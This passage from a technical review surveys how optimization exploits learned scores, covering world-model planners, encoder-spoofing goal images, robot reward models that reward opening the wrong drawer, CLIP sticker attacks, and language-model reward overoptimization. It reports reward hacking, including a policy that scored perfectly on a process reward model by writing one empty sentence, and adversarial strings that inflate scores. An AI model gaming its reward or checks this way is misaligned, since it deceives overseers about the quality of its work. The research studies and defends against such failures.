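The large losses on Wall come mostly from an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the positions stored with the images change by only one. The predictor learned both rates, so it predicted that an action would change the agent's position by half the true distance. Its average error on test data looked normal, but CEM found plans with oversized actions that exploited the difference between the two rates.

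Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, which lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success to 0.82. On a smaller set of 50 problems, retraining on the original positions gave a success of 0.42, compared with 0.84 for the corrected ones, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

The result on Wall is therefore weak evidence about what happens with good data, but better evidence that a search can find a flaw that ordinary tests miss. The Wall labels did not contribute to the losses on Reacher and Cube, so those losses need another explanation.

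### Retraining the predictor on difficult trajectories

Another approach is to improve the predictor so that the search has fewer errors to exploit. Agrawal and colleagues did this for planners that follow gradients. These planners use a differentiable predictor to calculate how each action should change to reduce the predicted cost. This is much faster than sampling thousands of sequences, but on PointMaze it lowered the predicted cost without lowering the real one. CEM showed almost no such gap, and Agrawal and colleagues describe it as more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues later also found no losses with CEM on PointMaze, but on Wall, with the same kind of model, CEM lost half of its solved problems.

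Agrawal and colleagues compared two ways to retrain DINO-WM. In online world modeling, they ran the gradient planner, carried out its plans in a simulator and trained the predictor on what really happened. In adversarial world modeling, they started from recorded steps, each with a representation z, an action a and the next representation z′. They searched for small changes δ_z and δ_a that made the prediction as wrong as possible, then trained the predictor F to give the recorded result anyway:

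minimize the average of max ‖F(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖².

The researchers used a single gradient step to approximate the maximum over changes within a fixed limit. This is adversarial training applied to the predictor's inputs instead of to images. The table gives the percentage of 50 problems solved with replanning.

| Task | Gradients, original model | Gradients, online | Gradients, adversarial | CEM, original model |
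|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial retraining let the gradient planner match or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Online retraining did poorly, even though the planner's own failures should be very relevant training data. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that missing data was not the main problem. Adversarial retraining made the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions and removed many local minima, while online retraining had little effect on either. But online retraining made only one pass over 500 to 6,000 new trajectories, so a longer run might have done better.

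Replanning also hides many failed searches in these results, because new pictures let the agent recover. In a test on Wall, the gradient planner using the adversarially retrained model solved 94% of problems with replanning but only 34% with a single plan.

### A goal image that the encoder misreads

DINO-WM's encoder stays fixed during this retraining, so even a perfect predictor would inherit the encoder's errors. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such errors in LeWorldModel, which turns each image into 192 numbers. Their main test used PushT, where the planner must push a T-shaped block to its position in the goal image.

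The attacker first renders a false goal with the block about 17 pixels away from its true target, twice the distance the task tolerates. The attacker then changes the true goal image, by at most 4/255 in each colour value, until its representation is close to the false goal's. People can't see the change. This produces an approximate feature collision between two images that show the block in different places.

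The planner, predictor and camera are unchanged. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the planner reached the true goal. The last column is for a planner that openly receives the image of the false goal.

| Task | Original image | Changed by up to 4/255 | Changed by up to 8/255 | False goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 87.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| TwoRoom | 86.0 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 38.4 |
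| Reacher | 61.2 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Cube | 70.0 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.6 |

Random noise of up to 8/255 had no effect on any task. The drop from the attack was smaller on Cube, where the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start of 73% of the episodes. The smaller drop doesn't mean that Cube's encoder is safer, because the attack changed the representation just as thoroughly there.

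The physical outcome shows that the attack redirects the planner rather than just disrupting it. As the permitted change grew from 1/255 to 8/255, the share of PushT episodes in which the block ended nearer to the false position than to the true one rose from 6% to 65%. In a typical successful attack, the block stopped 6.8 pixels from the false position and 12.8 pixels from the true one.

These outcomes are false activations in the strict sense. The representation of the real final image nearly matches the planner's target, but the block is in the wrong place. A more accurate predictor or a longer search would only bring the block closer to the false position. The round-trip check wouldn't help either, because the plan's actions and predicted results are consistent with each other. LeWorldModel's monitor compares each predicted representation with the next camera image, so it never checks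 the goal image.

The attacker in this study had the encoder's weights and could edit the digital image directly. The planner did not find the encoder's error by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary planning ends in such an error.

Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, found a more ordinary source of encoder errors, imprecision. In a cube-stacking task, success requires the robot's hand to be within 2 cm of its goal position. When they estimated the hand's position from LeWorldModel's representation with a weighted sum, the median error was 3.2 cm. For three general-purpose encoders, it was between 2.1 and 4.0 cm. A plan that leaves the hand 3 cm away may therefore look as good as one that succeeds, although a nonlinear readout might recover the position more precisely.

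Hara and Suzuki then added a training loss term that rewards the representation for containing the positions on which success depends. Training on the hand's position reduced its error to 0.14 cm but didn't raise the success rate on this task. Training on the positions of both the hand and the object raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, from a baseline of 30.1%. The planner uses only the distance between representations, so it isn't enough for them to contain the right information.

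### When the distance doesn't measure progress

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) defines a direction's metric leverage as its average contribution to the squared distance between two representations. Suppose two representations differ by 1 in each of 100 numbers, where one number encodes position and the other 99 encode irrelevant details. Position contributes only 1% of the squared distance, even though a readout can recover it exactly.

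Singh (2026) demonstrated the problem in a copy of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*. A simple readout recovered the agent's position almost perfectly. But the average distance between representations rose only from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. A planner minimizing this distance could therefore reduce it by moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of 37 failures, the agent ended farther from the goal than it had started.

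The pattern appears in other models and tasks. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports similar flattening for LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a third model. On PushT, Bhosikar and colleagues found that the rank correlation between distance in the representation and physical distance was 0.57 for the closest 0.1% of scene pairs but only 0.11 for the farthest 95%, so distance in the representation is informative mainly near the goal.

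This failure happens because the planner can't search far enough ahead to reach the goal. Singh's planner predicted 25 steps ahead when the goal was 100 steps away, so it had to choose among states far from the goal, which the cost ranked poorly. This differs from a false activation because the goal still has a cost of zero and no other state can score better.

This problem remains even with a perfect predictor and a perfect encoder. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) showed this on 16 robot tasks by replacing the world model with the real simulator and measuring the true distance between the current and desired positions of the hand and the objects. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was 20 steps away. Some tasks require a detour, such as moving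 the gripper into position before grasping, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead avoids detours because they increase the distance at first.

More search helps here, unlike on Wall. Success with the learned world model and no replanning rose from 23% to 47% when the planning horizon was long enough to reach the goal. With replanning, expert subgoals that were each five steps away raised success to 76%.

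### Learning a better goal cost

A designer can also replace the distance with a learned cost. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two images, using only recorded episodes. Success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 98% with no change to the encoder or predictor. A cost based on the straight-line distance between decoded positions reached 88%. This cost measured physical distance more accurately but did not account for the wall between the rooms. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the learned cost was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while the original cost was 4% lower.

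Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, studied a similar two-room task called DotWall. They first calculated the original cost for a picture of the ball at every permitted position, which ruled out predictor errors. The cost was often low just across the wall from the goal, because the picture there looks like the goal picture even though the route to the goal is long.

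They then trained a small network to adjust the representations before the planner compares them. The network learned from the order of images in successful runs, since later images should usually be closer to the goal. Training began with starting points near the goal, where the original cost already worked, and gradually moved outward. The planner's success rate rose from 54% to 98% on DotWall and from 82% to 96% on PointMaze. Where the wall blocked the direct path, the planner solved 22 of 23 problems, up from 4. The adjusted cost also ranked positions better when the researchers moved the wall and the door, although they did not test planning in those layouts.

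A learned cost can introduce new errors because it is trained on real representations but the planner applies it to predicted ones, which may differ. With the original weights of LeWorldModel, whose predictor was less accurate than the copy's, Singh found that the learned cost's average error was 74% higher on predicted representations than on real ones. Training on both kinds reduced the gap to 11%, but the planner then reached only 34% of the distant goals, compared with 70% for the cost based on decoded positions and 14% for the original distance. Singh therefore recommends the simpler, position-based cost when the predictor is inaccurate, even though that cost doesn't account for walls.

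## Robots trained on a visual reward model

The planners in the previous section worked toward a picture of the goal. A robot can also learn from a written instruction. A reward model scores how well a video of each attempt matches the instruction, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

### How a reward model scores a video

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives an instruction and eight video frames. Its core is a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. Small readouts turn the network's representation at each frame into two numbers, the share of the task completed so far and the probability that the task has succeeded. The observation o(s) is therefore the eight frames, and the instruction is an extra input to the encoder.

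Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million recordings. In a successful demonstration, the correct progress value rises evenly to 1 at the end. Failed attempts usually have no progress labels, so the model also learns to pick the better of two videos. To make the score depend on the instruction, the researchers paired videos with instructions for other tasks and set the correct progress to zero.

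Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained similar models to rate a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of their recordings showed successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short and by writing new instructions that the videos did not satisfy. On a real robot, training with the larger model, RoboReward-8B, raised the success rate at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. Training with rewards given by a person raised it to 90%. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the robots trained on it. They concluded that such accuracy tests are a good guide to a reward model's usefulness.

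Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a task in which a robot arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. During training, RoboReward reported 51 successes, but 45 were false, often because the robot had moved some other object. Robometer reported 18 successes, all of them real. This suggests that Robometer distinguished the bowl from other objects.

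### Success and failure rise together

On a real robot, a person has to watch each attempt to check whether a high score was correct. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so researchers can calculate the intended property directly while the reward model receives only rendered images. Luo and colleagues used a simulator to study the drawer task described at the start. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer ends less than 54 mm open and the upper drawer, which starts partly open, opens more than 20 mm further.

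The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per run. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
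| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Both numbers rose in all five runs that used Robometer's success probability as the reward. The 1.6-point change under the completion signal is within the margin of error. The starting policy, training method and number of attempts were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

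The published recipe combines Robometer's progress estimates with a rule that ends an attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, the probability passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

The effect was smaller with another starting policy and drawer layout, where Robometer training raised the success rate by 8.4 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after this training. Of the attempts that had first failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

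Policies from the first experiment also ran on a real robot arm and cabinet, without further training. Over 120 trials each, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials for the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any other policy.

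### Why the usual checks missed it

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen it rise. The reward model, Robometer, also looked accurate overall. Its AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, meaning that it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

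The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognize. Robometer's AUROC against those was 0.914, so

(72/424) · 0.539 + (352/424) · 0.914 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. The second drawer layout came close to this case. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 37% of the time, but the overall AUROC was 0.81.

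These results don't contradict the correlation Lee and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues measured how often trained robots succeeded, and the success rate rose here too. Their measure doesn't distinguish a robot that fails by doing nothing from one that fails by opening the wrong drawer, a difference that could matter a great deal to the robot's owner.

### An outcome grows if it outscores what it replaces

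The wrong-object failures grew even though their average score, 0.61, was slightly below the successes' 0.64. The KL-optimal policy, which multiplies the probability of an attempt with score r by exp(r/β)/Z, explains why. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. If an outcome has a share p of the attempts and an average score m_c, and the average over all attempts is m, its new share is therefore approximately

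p · (1 + (m_c − m)/β).

Weak optimization makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average. Here the overall average was only 0.32, because the other failures averaged about 0.18. With β = 10, successes would become 3.2% more common and wrong-object failures 2.9% more common, both replacing other failures, which achieved little and would become 1.4% less common.

False activations that score just below genuine successes can therefore become more common, at least at first. In the earlier example where they scored 0.9 instead of 1, enough search removed them because every success outscored every false activation. Robometer's scores for individual successes and false activations overlap, so the result of strong optimization depends on which of the two has more of the very highest scores.

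Luo and colleagues restricted a policy to choosing among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, from which a frozen network generated the robot's movements. In this setting, wrong-object failures usually outscored successes. In one run, these failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer tracking the success rate would have noticed this failure, but not the milder one.

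The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions for a second task before training on it. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy was the alternative to stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between these two outcomes, not between each outcome and the average of all attempts.

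When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. With the decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. With the target in that position, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52. In a third version, the decoy was sometimes blue, and Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low. The policy chose the same position whether the decoy was red or blue, so overall the score favoured the target's position.

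| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted growth of wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | near-red | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | near-red | no | 18% → 0% |
| First | near-red or blue | no | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first version, training on the simulator's success signal eliminated the wrong stacks, so the task did not make the error unavoidable.

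A developer can also use this comparison as a test before training. The developer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, and checks whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace. This took 120 to 512 attempts, far fewer than a training run. The predictions were correct in all nine experiments where the researchers trained the full policy, although they made two of them only after training. The developer has to know in advance which kind of failure to look for.

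### Hiding the wrong drawer's movement

Penalizing distance from the starting policy more strongly would only slow the growth of wrong-object failures, so the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues changed it by altering the images given to Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they went back to the eight moments that Robometer scores, returned every object the instruction did not name to its initial position, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction.

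If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer where it started and the middle drawer still closed. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Only the observation changed, while the encoder and readout stayed the same. OpenAI's researchers also changed only the observation when they added lines to the gripper scene, but they were adding missing evidence, whereas this change removes misleading evidence.

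Training on this re-rendered reward raised the success rate on the drawer task by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the completion signal. In the stacking version where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, there were no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies.

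Two control experiments support this explanation. When the researchers rendered the frames again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. They also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. This failed on the drawer task because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with this rule lowered successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

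The re-rendered reward works without outcome labels but requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It can't correct mistakes about the named object itself, such as when the middle drawer looks further open than it is.

### A coarse feature or a false activation

The wrong-drawer attempts show that ordinary behavior can cause false activations, not just exotic inputs such as optimized images and pictures of diamonds. The starting policy already produced these attempts in about one in seven simulated trials and one in twelve real ones, so training only had to make a common mistake more common. In such a case, false activations are not rare enough to ignore, and penalizing unfamiliar outcomes does not prevent them.

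Robometer may have misidentified the open drawer, or it may only ever have tracked whether any drawer was open. Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction while keeping the videos the same. The table gives Robometer's average scores.

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
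| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The score clearly depends on the kind of task, but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle one still scored higher. RoboReward-8B made the same error. This is good evidence that the drawer feature was too coarse from the start and that training the robot only revealed the problem.

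A network can learn to tell successes from wrong-object failures. For the second drawer layout, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 384 labelled attempts, using image features from the robot's own cameras. It ranked successes above these failures 86% of the time. Using its output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. This doesn't show whether Robometer's representation contains the same information, because the classifier used a different encoder and different cameras.

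The cubes are a less clear case of coarseness. Robometer's average scores were 0.12 to 0.17 for stacks of the blue decoy and 0.52 to 0.67 for stacks of the near-red one, so its score depends on which cube the robot stacks when the colours differ clearly. Its high scores for the near-red cube look more like an error about colour. Neither explanation fits the preference for one starting position, since the instruction doesn't mention position.

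The drawer feature may be coarse because of the training data. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but Liang and colleagues drew these pairs from the whole dataset, so the activity or the scene alone would often reveal the mismatch. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

### Image-text similarity as a score

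A simpler score comes from CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. For an image x and a text c with representation t(c), the score is the cosine similarity

φ(x)·t(c) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖t(c)‖).

The text therefore supplies the direction of the goal feature, and a designer can set a new goal by writing a sentence.

Even an image that fits its text well usually has a similarity score of no more than about 0.3, so other images can score much higher. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a picture of sunflowers and followed the gradient to raise its similarity to the titles and artists of ten famous artworks at once. With pixel values kept close to the normal range, the image stayed fairly clear and its average score reached nearly 0.66, with 0.709 for the "Mona Lisa". An actual picture of the Mona Lisa would score much lower, so it would be a poor result for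 a system that maximizes this similarity.

The scores of these optimized images depended heavily on colour. Converting the images to grayscale lowered their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals, and a detector based on this difference was right 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to keep an image's score high in both colour and grayscale, but they did not test the detector against images optimized for both.

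Printed words in a robot's surroundings can also raise the similarity. CLIP was trained on images that often contain text, and a label can outweigh the appearance of the labeled object. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested this in *Not What You Asked For* with a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. They put a sticker with the object's name on a surface the robot would pass before reaching the real object.

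The robot treated an object as its goal if its similarity score reached 0.28. Without stickers, this threshold separated the real goal, which scored between 0.28 and 0.30, from other objects, which scored between 0.17 and 0.25. However, a clearly visible sticker could also reach the threshold. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes, taking the sticker itself in 37 and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because the robot would have stopped recognizing the real object.

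The 59 episodes were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot could at least find the object and carry it to its destination when there were no stickers. Iranmanesh and Liu also added the CLIP component, because the robot's original detector does not respond to printed words in this way. The attack rate therefore applies to this design and is weak evidence about household robots in general.

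The robot stored the wrong label in a map of the house and later picked up the object without checking again. Iranmanesh and Liu proposed a second check just before the grasp but did not test it. If that check used the same encoder, it might well repeat the error, because the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for the object.

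## Language models trained on a learned score

A reward model for a language model receives the prompt and the complete response, so nothing is hidden from it the way the robot's gripper hid things from the camera. It can still give a bad response a high score, because it has to infer from the text whether the response is correct or helpful. Developers usually train it on people's choices between two responses, then train the language model (the policy) to write responses that score higher.

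### A large reward model in place of people

Researchers need many human judgments to measure how far true quality falls behind the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true result.

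Their measure of optimization pressure was d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If R is the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α increases the gain, and a larger β increases the loss from the proxy's errors. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples but would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because every training step can move the policy further.

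Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score eventually declined, whereas independent, normally distributed errors would only have made it rise more slowly than the proxy score, so these proxies must have had errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

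Larger proxies had a smaller β. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues suspected this result depended on their training settings.

They found no clean formula for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the starting policy ignores reward, a policy with divergence K from it can gain at most

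K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive t. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K), which has the same square-root form as the early part of the best-of-n curve. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others, so the gain can't exceed what the best of the covered responses offers. That amount is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

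The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of about log n − 1, so with ten times as many comparisons, it is worth drawing only about three to ten times as many samples, depending on which of the paper's bounds is closer to the truth.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the number of comparisons, M, affects the gold score, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. The experiments used a gold model and optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting sampled responses, so they don't show whether the relationship holds for human preferences or trained policies.

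In this theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the reward given the comparisons, so a higher proxy score never means a lower expected reward, and excess optimization is wasted but not harmful. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from the ways in which trained networks fall short of this ideal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports similar declines in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

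All experiments with a gold model share a weakness, because the gold model is also a neural network and any error it shares with the proxy counts as a success. Gao and colleagues also advised caution in extrapolating their curves to systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models of 2022 could not do.

### Three tests of models that score reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three open process reward models for mathematics, two from Skywork with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and one from Qwen with 7 billion. Skywork's score for a whole solution is the score of its last step, which estimates the chance of success. Qwen's is the lowest step score, because it was trained to find the first mistake.

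The mildest test changed existing solutions without any optimization. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two larger models.

| Change | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.15 | −0.78 |
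| Question removed | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, as should be the case. Qwen's score fell sharply for most wrong numbers and false assumptions, but barely fell when there was no question. Skywork's score fell more than Qwen's when the question was missing, and much less for false assumptions.

In the next test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They started each position in the string as a mixture of all tokens, followed the gradient of the score, and gradually forced each mixture toward a single token. They optimized each string on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and tested it on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2025.

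| Model | Optimized solutions, no string | With 100 tokens | New solutions, no string | With 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The strings that worked on the smallest model were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They worked almost as well on the new solutions, so the weakness extended beyond the eight texts used in the search. The larger Skywork model's score changed little. Qwen's score fell. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's use of the lowest step score, since raising one step's score can lower another's.

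But the gradient search may have ended below its starting point because it was a poor search. The last test supports this, because reinforcement learning found a false activation that the gradient search had missed. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on AIME 2024 with the process reward model's score as the only reward. Qwen's score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the lowest step score was high.

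With the smaller Skywork model as the reward, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had produced the gain, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after the rewording. The share of the gain that came from style was therefore

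(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%.

The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it wasn't a gain in correct reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero. The drop of 0.169 is much larger than the 0.02 drop that rewording caused for ordinary solutions in the first test. That test used the larger Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a reward model can be quite sensitive to style in text that training has optimized even when it is insensitive to style in ordinary text.

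The low accuracy shows that the score rose without any improvement in the answers. A better reward might not have improved them either, since AIME problems are very hard for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and Tiwari and colleagues did not compare these runs with training on correct answers.

### Training a reward model on its own false activations

If optimization can find false activations, a developer can collect them and use them as training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this with a method called Adv-RM. It needs two reward models, R₁ and R₂. A language model learns to write responses that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores poorly, by maximizing

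R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ stays above its average for ordinary responses. Below that level, the reward is always lower. In the experiments λ was about 10, so a low score from R₂ mattered much more than an even higher one from R₁. This weighting was important. In a test with a gold model, equal weights reduced the share of successful attacks from 93% to 16%.

Bukharin and colleagues applied the method to three large reward models. Four people compared the resulting responses with others that the reward model had scored lower. The table shows how often they preferred the lower-scored response, for Adv-RM and for a policy trained for too long.

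| Reward model | Example of what scored highly | Adv-RM | Excessive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Even the largest of these models gave high scores to text that people could easily recognize as bad. Excessive training led to far fewer such cases, and in the test with a gold model it often produced good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

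To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the adversarial responses with better ordinary ones, added the pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training, but their best performance rose only slightly. Most of the benefit was not visible on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, where the repaired model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

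The same experiments help explain when disagreement between reward models is a useful warning. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among adversarial responses. Penalizing disagreement during training may therefore add noise in ordinary cases, although large disagreements are worth investigating.

Adv-RM can't find a false activation that both reward models score highly. This gap could be serious if similar training data give networks similar errors, although the attacks in this study transferred weakly or not at all between the three large models. The method takes about three times the computation of ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 adversarial responses made the final policy worse, perhaps because the responses were too similar. It also labels every adversarial response as the worse one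 without human review, and the table suggests that some of these labels would be wrong.

Using several reward models together is a simpler defence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Bukharin and colleagues conclude from this and later work that such ensembles slow the exploitation of errors but do not prevent it.

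A developer can also replace the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the gold score if α and β stayed the same and the rounds' distances summed to d. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments each round brought a smaller gain than the one before.

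*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model with much less computation. The reward model also receives the policy's internal representation of each response, and only its final layers change after each training step. The method raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, by 5.2% to 8.0%. The updates need no new human labels, because they treat the response with the highest current score as better than the one with the lowest. If the highest-scoring response is a false activation, the update will strengthen the error.

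### A probe on a frozen model as the reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses learned features as the reward. The researchers, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, wanted to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as facts) in Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Their reward has almost exactly the form g(φ(o(s))). The encoder φ is a frozen copy of the original Gemma, and the readout g is a probe, a small network that estimates one property from the encoder's representation.

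The system works in four steps:

1. One probe marks each factual claim in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether the claim is false.
2. If a claim looks false, the policy reviews it separately and either maintains, retracts or corrects it.
3. A third probe estimates whether a retraction properly resolves the error, and a fourth does the same for corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring retractions and corrections more likely.

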